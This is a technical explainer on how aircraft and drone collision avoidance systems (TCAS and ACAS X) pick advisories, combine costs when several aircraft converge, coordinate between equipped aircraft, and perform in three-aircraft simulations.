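# Stress Testing Aircraft and Drone Collision Avoidance When Three or More Aircraft Converge

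## Collision avoidance systems and how they are normally tested

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks traffic near the aircraft carrying it and, when a collision looks likely within the next minute, instructs the pilot or autopilot to manoeuvre. Airliners have carried one such system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), since the 1990s. Its designated successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), has versions for airliners, helicopters and drones. Engineers have designed and tested both systems mostly on pairwise encounters, which cover the last minute or so before two aircraft come closest to each other. Three or more aircraft seldom converge at once, but when they do, a manoeuvre that resolves one conflict can create another.

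*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes collision avoidance as the last of three layers of protection. The first is airspace design and flight planning. For example, eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The second is separation during flight, when controllers keep aircraft apart or pilots do so by looking out of the window. The collision avoidance system works independently of both layers and acts only when they have failed.

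Plans for low-altitude drone traffic follow the same pattern. UAS traffic management (UTM) is a set of services through which drone operators share their flight plans and adjust those that conflict, mainly before take-off. Once airborne, a drone uses detect and avoid in place of a pilot's eyes to sense other aircraft and keep a comfortable distance from them. Last-moment avoidance handles any conflicts that remain. The second layer keeps much larger margins than the third. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith) lists separation thresholds for large uncrewed aircraft en route of 4,000 feet horizontally, 450 feet vertically and about 35 seconds to closest approach, while a near-collision means 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. How often the last layer must handle several aircraft at once therefore depends on how well the first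 two work.

### From track to manoeuvre

A collision avoidance system first tracks nearby aircraft. TCAS sends radio interrogations to their transponders, once every five seconds at low threat and once a second at higher threat. It calculates range from the delay of each reply and reads altitude from the reply itself. Bearing is harder to measure, and its errors persist from one reading to the next. Newer equipment also uses ADS-B, the satellite-derived position that many aircraft broadcast, and drones may add radar or cameras to find aircraft without transponders. Software filters these readings into a track for each nearby aircraft. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the other aircraft is called the intruder.

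In roughly the last 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, the crew gets two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory points out the intruder and prepares the pilots for a resolution advisory (RA), which may follow. If the threat grows, the system issues the RA, an instruction to climb, descend, level off or limit vertical speed. Some newer versions can also command a turn. Pilots train to respond to a first RA within five seconds, and the RA takes priority over instructions from air traffic control.

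TCAS uses rules to choose an RA. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, and if the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance both fall below set thresholds, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent. The direction that leaves more vertical distance becomes the sense of the advisory, up or down. TCAS then selects the gentlest instruction in that sense that still gives the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 feet and the sense is down. Limiting the climb or levelling off would leave too little separation, but a descent at 1,500 feet per minute would leave enough, so TCAS selects it instead of a descent at 2,500 feet per minute.

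These projections assume that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then follows the advisory. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted its TCAS advisory. Katz and colleagues list the gap between TCAS's fixed assumptions and actual behaviour as one factor in the accident. Nuisance alerts are a more common complaint. Rosenkrans (2014) reports in *ACAS X* that more than 80 percent of TCAS alerts occur when the two aircraft are safely and deliberately separated. Changing the rules to suppress these alerts can alter TCAS's behaviour in other situations in ways that are hard to predict, which is a large part of why the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paid for a new design.

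### The ACAS X family and its status

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe jointly write the technical standards for these systems. Regulators then issue one document for approving the equipment and another for approving its installation in an aircraft. The table shows the progress of each version as of June 2026. Its main sources are the FAA's status report from that month (2026) and RTCA's committee page, *SC-147, Traffic Alert & Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*. The consultation date for Xr comes from EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026).

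| System | Built for | Advice | Standard and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | Larger crewed aircraft | Vertical | In service; mandatory in most of the world |
| ACAS Xa | The same aircraft, as a replacement for TCAS II | Vertical | DO-385A (June 2023); FAA installation guidance expected April 2027 |
| ACAS Xo | Special operations, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways | Vertical | Same standard as Xa |
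| ACAS Xu | Large uncrewed aircraft | Vertical and horizontal | DO-386 (December 2020); FAA installation guidance expected June 2028 |
| ACAS sXu | Small drones | Vertical and horizontal | Standard complete |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and air taxis | Vertical and horizontal | Draft; consultation ran to May 2026, still in work in June |

Certified equipment has lagged behind the Xa and Xu standards. The FAA stopped taking applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022, but FAA briefing slides from September 2023 recorded no certifications of Xa equipment and no applications for them. The FAA did not sign the order that lets manufacturers seek approval for Xu equipment until February 2026, more than five years after the standard appeared, according to an FAA report from March 2026. TCAS II is still the system that regulators require.

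Pressure for change rose after a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., in January 2025. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS worked as designed in that accident, but they take the accident as evidence that Xr is needed. AIN (2026) reported that the NTSB, the US accident investigator, has since recommended that newly built aircraft subject to the TCAS rules carry the appropriate version of ACAS X. The NTSB also asked the FAA to study whether Xa could safely issue alerts at lower altitudes than it does now and, if so, to require a retrofit of the appropriate version on all aircraft subject to those rules. According to a summary from the House Armed Services Committee, the ALERT Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would set a deadline for retrofitting Xa to selected aircraft and instruct the FAA to get the Xr standard finished. In its analysis, the NTSB objects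 that the bill does not fully carry out its recommendations on lower alerting altitudes and the retrofit.

### A table solved for one intruder

ACAS X replaces the rules of TCAS with a table that lists, for each situation, a numerical cost for every available advisory, including no advisory. The system picks the option with the lowest cost. In Rosenkrans's example, issuing no advisory has a cost of 0.8 and levelling off has a cost of 0.1, so the system instructs the pilot to level off. The system repeats this comparison every second.

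The costs come from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices whose outcomes are partly random. The vertical version describes a situation with five quantities: the altitude difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the advisory already in force, and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The model assigns probabilities to what may follow each situation. In the model, the intruder accelerates at random around its present course, and the pilot responds after a random delay. Designers then assign penalties to events. In the scheme Rosenkrans describes, the penalty is 1 for a near-collision and 0.01 for an alert, so an alert is justified if it removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of a near-collision. Strengthening or reversing an advisory also carries a penalty.

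A computer solves the model on the ground, working backwards from the moment of closest approach. If c(s, a) is the immediate penalty for advisory a in situation s, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that situation s′ follows, the table entry is

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all possible next situations and the minimum over the advisories a′ available there. One second before closest approach the calculation is easy, because almost nothing can still change. Those results feed the entries for two seconds before, and so on back. In flight the system has only to look entries up. Since its sensors are imperfect, it takes several likely situations, weights each by its probability and averages their costs. It also adds some costs on the spot, for example against descending near the ground.

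The solution includes behaviour that few people would write down as a rule. For example, when two level aircraft approach at almost the same altitude, it is often better to wait briefly before alerting, until it is clearer which will end up higher.

All of this concerns one ownship and one intruder. A second intruder would add its own altitude difference, vertical speed and time to loss of separation. With a grid of, say, 20 values for each, the table would grow 8,000-fold, and a third intruder would multiply it by 8,000 again. The designers therefore kept the one-intruder table, and when there are several threats, the system combines the table's values for each intruder in flight, a step known as utility fusion. This means the table's entries were optimised only for encounters with a single intruder.

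### Counting failures

Actual collisions are too rare to measure, so analysts count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The limits are smaller for small drones. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be a real collision. The standard measure is the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. In simulations, TCAS reduced collision risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of roughly 0.13) when one aircraft carried it, and by a factor of about 62 (roughly 0.016) when both carried it and both crews complied.

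A near mid-air collision (NMAC) that occurs with a collision avoidance system on board is unresolved if it would also have happened without the system, and induced if it would not have. Suppose analysts simulate a million encounters and find 10,000 NMACs without the system. They rerun the same encounters with it and find 1,000 NMACs, of which 800 are among the original 10,000 and 200 are new. The risk ratio is 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.10, made up of 0.08 unresolved and 0.02 induced. A system with 200 unresolved and 800 induced NMACs would have the same risk ratio, but pilots would have good reason to trust it less.

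A risk ratio also depends on the encounters used to calculate it. In 2014, a prototype of ACAS X had 40 to 60 percent of the NMAC probability of TCAS on one set of encounters and issued 30 to 40 percent fewer RAs. The Air Current gives different figures for ACAS X on aeroplanes, with a 20 percent lower risk of collision and 65 percent fewer nuisance alerts. Later tuning and the choice of encounters may each explain part of the difference, but the published figures do not show how much each contributes.

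### The standard test

The encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near one another. For the models behind ACAS X, analysts extracted encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, then fitted two linked probability networks to those encounters. One network generates the starting positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and the other generates how their motion changes at each time step. The model draws the two paths jointly when controllers are handling both aircraft, because a controller's intervention affects both, and separately when the aircraft are flying visually. There are fewer radar tracks of small drones, so their models also use sources such as maps of infrastructure.

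In Monte Carlo sampling, analysts draw encounters at random from the model, simulate each with and without the system, and count the near mid-air collisions (NMACs). If one encounter in 10,000 ends in an NMAC, a million encounters yield about 100 NMACs, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 percent. If the rate is one in a billion, analysts need billions of simulations. They can reduce this number with importance sampling, which draws dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then corrects for this. The development of ACAS X alternated between simulation and redesign for 15 months.

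Flight tests serve more to check simulation results than to cover new situations. Two development campaigns for Xa flew 279 scripted encounters, all planned so that the aircraft would stay safely apart whatever the system did. When Rorie and Smith tested Xr over Long Island Sound, one helicopter carried the system and another was the only intruder.

### What a third aircraft changes

For example, an aircraft might be flying level at 10,000 feet with an intruder approaching at the same altitude and a third aircraft passing overhead at 11,000 feet, an ordinary and safe spacing. Twenty-five seconds before it would meet the intruder, the first aircraft is instructed to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Its pilot takes five seconds to react, and the aircraft climbs about 500 feet in the remaining 20 seconds. This clears the intruder comfortably but halves the vertical distance to the third aircraft.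 If the third aircraft is descending, the remaining 500 feet may disappear too.

Counting NMACs by encounter or by pair of aircraft always gives the same result with two aircraft, but the results can differ with three or more. For example, an ownship using the system might escape the first intruder and then have an NMAC with the third aircraft. An analyst counting by encounter would record an unresolved NMAC, because one occurs both with and without the system, while an analyst counting by pair would record one prevented NMAC and one induced NMAC.

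Choosing each aircraft's sense, meaning whether it climbs or descends, also gets harder with a third aircraft. Two aircraft that both carry collision avoidance systems exchange messages so that one goes up and the other down. If three aircraft at about the same altitude all climb or descend, at least two must go the same way. Xu, sXu and Xr can also command turns, but even with two aircraft the best pair of turns depends on the geometry. The aircraft should turn in opposite directions when one overtakes the other, and both left or both right when they meet head-on.

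Tests built on pairwise encounters include no situations with three or more aircraft, and adding them in realistic proportion would barely change the overall risk ratio. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a third aircraft, and these encounters would be as dangerous as the rest without the system. If the system achieves a risk ratio of 0.10 with two aircraft but is useless with three, the overall risk ratio is 0.999 × 0.10 + 0.001 × 1, or about 0.101. Analysts therefore have to simulate multi-aircraft encounters separately to learn anything about them, and even then failures may be rare. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that random sampling does not steer a simulation towards failure. They built an automated search that does, for ACAS X prototypes in encounters of two and of three aircraft.

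## How the logic combines several threats

The ACAS X table covers only one intruder, so engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, who developed the logic for the FAA, had to find a way to use it for several at once. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes a prototype that uses utility fusion, which combines the costs for each intruder. TCAS also starts by treating each intruder separately, but it combines finished advisories instead of costs.

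### Why the table stops at one intruder

Each additional intruder would add three or more quantities to the table, which would quickly enlarge it. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's grid for the prototype, the altitude difference takes 31 values, the vertical speed of each aircraft 25, the time 41 and the state of the current advisory 19, for a total of about 15 million situations. A second intruder would multiply that number by 31 × 25 × 41, or 31,775, bringing the total to about 480 billion.

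Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that an early table for one intruder took up about 300 megabytes and took about ten minutes to compute on one thread of a desktop computer. If size and computing time both grew in proportion to the number of situations, a table for two intruders would take up about 9.5 terabytes and need seven months on the same computer. A table for three intruders would take up about 300 petabytes and need about 19,000 years. A data centre could probably compute the two-intruder table today, but every aircraft would have to carry it, and it would not cover a third intruder.

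The exact problem is even harder when the intruders also carry collision avoidance systems. Each system acts on its own imperfect sensor readings, and the best choice for one aircraft depends on what the others choose. Mathematicians model such problems as decentralised, partially observable Markov decision processes. Asmar and Kochenderfer rule out solving one here because the computation is intractable, especially with several threats.

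The alternative is decomposition, which splits an encounter with several intruders into one-intruder problems and then combines the answers. James Chryssanthacopoulos and Mykel Kochenderfer evaluated several such methods in *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011). All of them reuse the strategy already computed for a single threat.

Evaluating each intruder separately introduces an error that no method of combining the results can fully remove. Each cost in the table is the expected cost of issuing an advisory now and then doing whatever is best against that one intruder. With two intruders, one may rule out the best later manoeuvre against the other, so the table tends to understate the danger of waiting.

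### Rules in TCAS

TCAS runs its full single-threat procedure on each intruder to produce separate advisories. If only one intruder requires an advisory, TCAS issues that one. If several require advisories in the same sense, it issues the strongest. If the senses differ, it applies further rules that either choose one sense for all the intruders or limit vertical speed in both directions, which keeps the ownship roughly level.

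Engineers call this approach command arbitration. Its main drawback is that a finished advisory contains no information about the alternatives. An advisory to descend does not show whether climbing would have been nearly as good or disastrous, which matters when the advisory for another intruder is to climb.

*Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013), a master's thesis on the same prototype, plots the choices TCAS makes when two intruders approach in level flight at 7,300 and 7,700 feet. TCAS behaves much as if the two were a single aircraft with a larger protected zone and tends to avoid passing between them. Asmar writes that this works well with two intruders but tends to work less well with more.

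He also had a practical reason to keep such rules out of ACAS X. Engineers can recompute a cost table and load the new version without rewriting the software. Arbitration rules would probably refer to particular advisories, so engineers would have to rework the rules whenever the list of advisories changed.

### Two ways to fuse costs

Utility fusion keeps the costs of all the alternatives until the last step. Suppose there are n intruders, and let C(sᵢ, a) be the cost of advisory a if intruder i were the only one. This cost includes the value from the table and any online cost, meaning a penalty or bonus that the system adds in flight. A combining rule f turns the separate costs into one:

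C(s, a) = f(C(s₁, a), …, C(sₙ, a)).

The system then issues the advisory with the lowest combined cost. Asmar and Kochenderfer studied two combining rules. Min-sum adds the costs over all intruders, and min-max takes the largest:

min-sum: C(s, a) = Σᵢ C(sᵢ, a)

min-max: C(s, a) = maxᵢ C(sᵢ, a)

They use an invented example with two intruders and three options to show that the rules can disagree.

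| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for intruder 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Cost for intruder 2 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Maximum | 15 | 11 | 8 |

The logic would choose a descent if intruder 1 were the only threat and a climb if intruder 2 were. With both present, min-sum chooses the climb, with a total cost of 11, because it removes the danger from intruder 2 entirely, even though the cost for intruder 1 remains high. Min-max chooses the descent because its worst cost is 8, compared with 11 for the climb.

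If the costs measured only the risk of an NMAC, adding them would be the natural choice, since the expected number of NMACs is the sum of the risks from each intruder. Min-max counts only the worst intruder, so an advisory with costs of 8 and 8 gets the same score as one with costs of 8 and 0.

However, the costs also include penalties for disturbing the pilot, and min-sum counts these once per intruder even though the pilot receives only one advisory. In the prototype, an NMAC has a cost of 1 and an alert has a cost of 0.0025. Suppose an alert would reduce the probability of an NMAC with a nearby intruder by 0.004, and a second aircraft is too far away to matter. If the nearby intruder were alone, the alert would be justified because 0.004 exceeds 0.0025. With both aircraft present, min-sum counts the alert cost twice, for a total of 0.005, so the system does not alert until the risk has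 grown. The delay gets longer with more aircraft in range, even though an early alert is then especially valuable because there are fewer ways to avoid a collision.

With a single intruder, the sum and the maximum both equal that intruder's cost, so pairwise encounters cannot reveal a difference between the two rules or a fault in either.

### Leaving out aircraft that pose no threat

The distant aircraft in this example affects the decision although it poses no danger. Min-max can have the same problem when a distant aircraft has the largest cost for one of the options. Asmar and Kochenderfer therefore added an arbitration step before fusion. The system first works out what it would do about each intruder in isolation, then fuses only the costs of intruders that would cause an alert on their own.

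With this step, the prototype alerts at the same time as it would in an encounter with one intruder. The step also makes the two combining rules much more alike. Their plotted choices for two level intruders are nearly the same, and they differed little in simulations of three-aircraft encounters.

Arbitration also has the drawback of ignoring aircraft that are not yet threats. In the earlier example, an aircraft at 10,000 feet meets an intruder at the same altitude while a third aircraft passes in level flight at 11,000 feet. The third aircraft would not cause an alert on its own, so the system leaves its costs out when choosing between a climb and a descent. The system includes them only if the third aircraft becomes a threat, which may happen because the ownship has started to climb towards it.

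For ten seconds after issuing an advisory, the prototype discourages a change of direction by adding an online cost of 0.05 to any reversal, 20 times the cost of an alert. The penalty is meant to spare pilots a rapid series of contradictory instructions, and it does little harm in a pairwise encounter if the initial choice was sound. With a third aircraft, however, that choice may have been sound only for the intruder the system was considering.

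### Why fusion cannot alert early

Asmar proves in his thesis that neither rule will ever alert if the system would stay silent about every intruder taken singly. He argues by contradiction for min-max, but there is a shorter direct proof. Write 0 for "no alert" and suppose that, for every intruder i and every advisory a,

C(sᵢ, 0) ≤ C(sᵢ, a).

For min-sum, adding these inequalities over all intruders gives C(s, 0) ≤ C(s, a). For min-max, let k be the intruder for which staying silent costs most. Then

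C(s, 0) = C(sₖ, 0) ≤ C(sₖ, a) ≤ maxᵢ C(sᵢ, a) = C(s, a).

In both cases, every advisory has a cost at least as high as that of staying silent. The same argument applies to any combining rule whose result never falls when the cost for one intruder rises, so switching to another formula of this kind would not solve the problem.

The limitation matters most in a sandwich encounter, where the ownship has one threat above it and another below. Suppose the ownship flies level at 7,500 feet towards intruders at 7,300 and 7,700 feet, and it needs 400 feet of vertical separation. If only the lower intruder were there, the ownship would need to climb 200 feet, which takes 8 seconds at 1,500 feet per minute, plus 5 seconds for the pilot to react. To pass 400 feet above both intruders, it has to climb 600 feet, which takes 24 seconds plus the reaction time. The climb alert must therefore come 29 seconds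 before the aircraft meet instead of 13, even without allowing for the time needed to build up vertical speed. A policy computed for one intruder is not optimized to alert that early.

Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest a bonus for alerting once several intruders come within some threshold, but they did not include one in the prototype. They accept that the prototype's alerts can come later than ideal in some sandwich encounters, especially with unequipped intruders. In their plots, TCAS alerts earlier than the prototype when the ownship is in the middle.

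### The multi-threat level-off

An aircraft that can no longer get above or below both intruders may still be able to pass between them. The prototype has a multi-threat level-off for this case, which limits both climb and descent to 250 feet per minute. Asmar explains that the level-off is not in the table because the system might otherwise also issue it against a single intruder, where it would be undesirable.

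The system therefore has to derive a cost for the level-off from other advisories. It begins by finding the best advisory against each intruder in isolation and noting its sense. In that sense, it looks up the cheapest corrective advisory, such as a climb or a descent, and the cheapest preventive one, which is "do not climb" or "do not descend". It fuses the corrective costs across all intruders, does the same with the preventive costs, and takes the smaller result:

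C(level-off) = min{ f(C(s₁, a₁ᶜ), …, C(sₙ, aₙᶜ)), f(C(s₁, a₁ᵖ), …, C(sₙ, aₙᵖ)) },

where aᵢᶜ and aᵢᵖ are the corrective and preventive advisories for intruder i.

In the two-intruder example, the formula uses the cost of descending for intruder 1, which is 7, and the cost of climbing for intruder 2, which is 0. Their sum and maximum are both 7, which is lower than the cost of the best single advisory under either rule. If the level-off is available, min-sum and min-max therefore both choose it instead of disagreeing over whether to climb or descend.

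The result also shows a weakness in the formula, which gives the level-off the benefit of descending away from one intruder and climbing away from the other, although the ownship will do neither. This is reasonable if both intruders carry collision avoidance systems, because they will receive messages telling them to move apart. With unequipped intruders, the formula can make flying level look much safer than it is.

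The prototype also gives the level-off a bonus of 0.005 when it begins and 0.001 for each further second. Without these bonuses, the level-off would have exactly the same cost with respect to an intruder as another advisory, and the system would not favor it.

Asmar's thesis instead uses checks to decide when to issue a level-off. The system issues one if the best advisories against two intruders have opposite senses, or if two aircraft with priority send it contradictory instructions. Another check blocks the level-off close to unequipped intruders. Asmar describes the checks as quick and easy to implement, but recommends looking for a more principled method that makes better use of the optimised table.

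### Corrections for particular encounters

Asmar and Kochenderfer added several online costs to stop the level-off, or the fusion that leads to it, from causing NMACs. They illustrate each cost with a simulated encounter that ends in an NMAC without it.

The pilot can follow only one advisory at a time, so the prototype keeps a single estimate of which advisory that is and uses it in the lookup for every intruder. The table has no entry for a level-off, so after one the prototype records "do not descend" if the ownship is descending and "do not climb" otherwise. Sharing the estimate avoids contradictory assumptions about the pilot, but it distorts the penalty for alerting. The table applies this penalty only when no advisory is in force. After an alert against one intruder, an alert against any other carries no penalty, so the system may react too soon to an aircraft that is not yet a threat.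 Min-sum has the opposite problem because it counts the penalty for the same alert several times.

In the encounter that shows this problem, aircraft B starts to climb after 5 seconds because of aircraft C. One second later, when a climb no longer carries a penalty, B also selects a climb with respect to aircraft A and sends A an instruction not to climb. A has to comply, so it first delays and then descends. This forces B to keep climbing, and the encounter ends in an NMAC.

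The correction gives "no alert" a bonus of 0.0025 for any intruder that had not yet called for an alert, which exactly replaces the missing penalty. B then takes no action against A until 23 seconds, when it selects a descent. The descent against A and the climb against C combine into a level-off, and the aircraft avoid the NMAC. In his thesis, Asmar describes the effect of sharing the estimate as relatively small, but he and Kochenderfer rank this correction as one of the two most useful in their simulations.

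Another correction deals with manoeuvres that would take the ownship through another aircraft's altitude. In the example, two aircraft carry ACAS X and a third is unequipped. After 22 seconds, one equipped aircraft needs to descend through the unequipped aircraft's altitude, but its best advisory for the other equipped aircraft is "do not descend". Because these conflict, the system issues a level-off, which stops the necessary descent and leads to an NMAC. The correction blocks the level-off when one intruder requires a crossing and the other only a preventive advisory, so that the crossing, which is more urgent, goes ahead.

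The remaining correction applies when an unequipped intruder is already close in altitude. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's example encounter, two unequipped intruders are 170 feet apart vertically. An aircraft flying halfway between them would pass 85 feet from each, inside the 100-foot limit for an NMAC, so no altitude between them is safe. The prototype therefore forbids leveling off within 150 feet vertically of an unequipped intruder, and the ownship continues its descent until it is clear. The version in Asmar's thesis permits the level-off if the ownship and the intruder are already moving apart vertically at more than 250 feet per minute.

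These repairs resemble the rules that ACAS X was meant to replace. The table comes from an optimisation, but engineers wrote the level-off conditions by hand after studying particular failures. These conditions have no effect in a pairwise encounter, so pairwise tests cannot show whether they cover enough cases or conflict with one another.

### Coordination in pairs

To agree on opposite senses with other equipped aircraft, ACAS X uses the same radio messages as TCAS, because the two systems will share the airspace for years. The exchange between two aircraft has five steps:

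1. One system selects an advisory against the other aircraft, for example a climb.
2. It sends the complement, an instruction that rules out the same sense for the other aircraft. For a climb, the message is "do not climb".
3. The other aircraft confirms receipt and limits itself to compatible advisories. ACAS X does this by adding an infinite cost to the incompatible ones.
4. If both aircraft have selected the same sense at the same moment, the one with the lower transponder address keeps its choice and the other reverses. The address is a unique 24-bit number.
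5. The sender repeats the message every second while the advisory lasts, then sends a cancellation.

Katz and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement in which the aircraft with the lower address always chooses first. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's more detailed account, whichever aircraft selects a sense first usually gets its choice, and the address only breaks ties.

The radio link itself is reliable. The sender transmits at full power and, if needed, repeats a message 6 to 12 times within a tenth of a second. As of 2013, Asmar and Kochenderfer knew of no coordination failure in TCAS operations. They add that small private aircraft would probably lack the equipment to send these messages, and that an alternative using ADS-B broadcasts would be less reliable.

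Timing caused more problems than transmission, even with two aircraft. In one simulated encounter, the aircraft with the higher address alerted first. Two seconds later, the aircraft with priority selected the same sense and forced the other to reverse. More reversals followed, and the aircraft passed 15 feet apart vertically. The prototype now makes the aircraft with priority respect the other's choice if the other alerted first. This change increased the separation in this encounter to 340 feet.

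In another encounter, the aircraft with priority reversed its advisory because its tracker had not yet detected that the other aircraft was complying, and the two ended up 35 feet apart. The prototype now blocks such a reversal for ten seconds after a conflicting message if the aircraft are within 200 feet vertically, which increased the separation in this encounter to 385 feet. The change also makes the system slower to reverse if the other crew ignores its advisory. A third correction stops an aircraft from dropping its advisory altogether when it receives an order to reverse.

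Messages remain pairwise even with three or more aircraft, so none can describe a plan for the whole group. Each system bases its message to an intruder on the best advisory against that intruder alone, and it sends an instruction only if this advisory is an alert. If the ownship climbs because of aircraft A and aircraft B is not yet a threat, the ownship sends A an instruction not to climb and sends B nothing. B has to detect the climb with its own sensors, even if it is bringing the ownship closer to B.

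During a level-off, the ownship sends different instructions to different intruders. Its best advisory against the aircraft above, considered in isolation, is to descend, so it tells that aircraft "do not descend". Its best advisory against the aircraft below, also in isolation, is to climb, so it tells that aircraft "do not climb". If both crews comply, the gap around the ownship stays open or widens.

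Pairwise messages can produce a workable plan for three aircraft. Suppose equipped aircraft A, B and C converge at the same altitude, with A having the lowest address and C the highest. A selects a climb and tells B and C not to climb. B selects a descent and tells C not to descend. C now has instructions from higher-priority aircraft not to climb or descend, and Asmar concludes that a level-off is its only logical choice. A passes above C, and B passes below it.

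This outcome depends on the order in which the aircraft choose, on how each crew responds, and on C's required path being clear of unequipped aircraft. The address ranking settles every disagreement between two aircraft, but it does not guarantee that the three pairwise results are compatible. A later automated search found a case in which three-way coordination deadlocked.

Asmar and Kochenderfer expected the prototype and TCAS to work together, even though they combine threats differently, because both use the same messages and start from single-threat advisories. Fusion also adds little computation. In Asmar's tests on one processor core, the time to select an advisory grew linearly with the number of intruders and was still only a few milliseconds with more than ten.

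### Later versions and horizontal manoeuvres

Katz and colleagues confirm that ACAS X still combines threats by utility fusion. They describe how the system finds the lowest utility of each action over all intruders, then selects the action whose lowest utility is highest. Since a utility is a cost with the sign reversed, this is the min-max rule.

ACAS Xu chooses turns using a separate table, also solved for one intruder. That table describes the encounter by the range and bearing of the intruder, the relative heading, both speeds, the advisory in force and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. An aircraft can turn to avoid threats above and below, but intruders can also block it horizontally. Katz and colleagues give an example with intruders at equal distances on opposite sides of the ownship. Turning left and turning right could be equally bad, so the logic selects no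 manoeuvre. If the intruder on the left is farther away, the logic turns the ownship left.

The best pair of turns depends on the geometry of the encounter, so horizontal coordination needs more than a fixed rule that matches each turn with its complement. Xu therefore has a second table just for messages. Engineers computed it in much the same way as the table of advisories, but its actions are "do not turn left" and "do not turn right". The aircraft with priority looks up its own turn, then the message to send. Since the message table also covers only two aircraft at a time, two aircraft with priority could in principle send opposite instructions to a third, which would prohibit it from turning either way.

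The review by Katz and colleagues does not specify whether the current standards keep the arbitration step, the level-off formula or the corrections from 2013, or with what values. It also does not explain how Xu weighs a turn against a climb when each would suit a different intruder, or how sXu adapts the method for small drones. Those details would have to come from the standards, such as DO-385A for Xa and DO-386 for Xu. Engineers continued to tune the logic after 2013, so a fault in how the prototype handles several threats may not remain in later versions, but it is a reason to test them for it.

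## Random simulation of three-aircraft encounters

Carpenter's *ACAS safety studies* (2004) reviews safety research on collision avoidance systems and covers only pairs of aircraft, except in one section on encounters with several. In *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (2009), Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith of MIT Lincoln Laboratory extended a US encounter model to three aircraft and ran TCAS on a million simulated encounters. In 2013, Asmar and Kochenderfer tested their ACAS X prototype with the same model.

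### Adding a third aircraft to the model

Billingsley and colleagues searched US radar data for pairwise encounters that shared an aircraft and had closest approaches within ten seconds of each other. They found 3,803 of these multi-threat encounters and about 400,000 pairwise ones, a ratio of roughly 1 to 105. More than 95 percent involved three aircraft, and one involved seven. The ten-second limit excludes, for example, a second intruder that the ownship meets 15 seconds after the first, even though the first advisory may have moved the ownship off its planned altitude by then.

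The pairwise model has 16 variables, and a full model of three aircraft would need at least 22. If each variable could take only five values, six more variables would multiply the number of combinations by 15,625, and analysts would have to estimate their probabilities from about a hundredth of the data. Billingsley and colleagues therefore built each encounter in steps:

1. They drew the ownship and the first intruder from the pairwise model, which sets their speeds, turn rates, vertical rates and relative position at closest approach.
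2. They kept the ownship's values, the class of airspace and the altitude band fixed.
3. They drew a second intruder that would plausibly meet this ownship, using a modified version of the pairwise model.

If x₁ stands for the ownship and x₂ and x₃ for the intruders, the exact probability of an encounter is

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁, x₂) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

and the model replaces it with

P(x₁, x₂) × P(x₃ | x₁).

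The third step required changes to the probability network because, in the original, some of the ownship's values depend on others that the analysts wanted to resample. They reversed some of the links so that all of the second intruder's values come last. One version places the second intruder above the ownship, and another places it below.

In the radar data, the two intruders had very similar statistics relative to the ownship, except for the horizontal distance at which they passed it. This difference arises partly because the analysts defined the first intruder as the horizontally closer aircraft. They gave the second intruder its own distribution of horizontal distances.

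The model matches how each intruder typically meets the ownship, but it does not directly relate the two intruders to each other. For example, two airliners on the same approach path normally stay a set distance apart, but the model may place them at almost any distance. The model also assumes that multi-threat encounters occur in the same kinds of airspace and at the same altitudes as pairwise ones.

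### TCAS with two intruders

In Billingsley and colleagues' simulations, only the ownship carried TCAS and both intruders carried transponders, the most common arrangement in the radar data. The simulator ran TCAS code from the manufacturer Honeywell. The pilot always responded to the first advisory after 5 seconds and to later ones after 2.5 seconds. The analysts varied the vertical order of the aircraft and the ranking of their transponder addresses.

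The multi-threat logic became active in 253,720 of the million encounters, and the results cover only these. The analysts compared these encounters with ones that had only the first intruder. They excluded NMACs between the two intruders, which TCAS on the ownship could not prevent.

| NMACs | One intruder | Two intruders |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented by TCAS | 39,711 | 39,327 |
| Unresolved | 316 | 700 |
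| Induced | 203 | 1,055 |

Adding a second intruder more than doubled the unresolved NMACs and increased the induced ones about fivefold. In one example, TCAS issued a descent advisory that would have taken the ownship safely past the first intruder. TCAS then began tracking the second intruder and switched to a multi-threat level-off advisory. The ownship avoided the first intruder but had an induced NMAC with the second. Billingsley and colleagues suggest that TCAS might have avoided NMACs with both intruders if it had started tracking the second one earlier.

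TCAS never issued incompatible advisories, such as a simultaneous climb and descent, and very few encounters had induced NMACs with both intruders.

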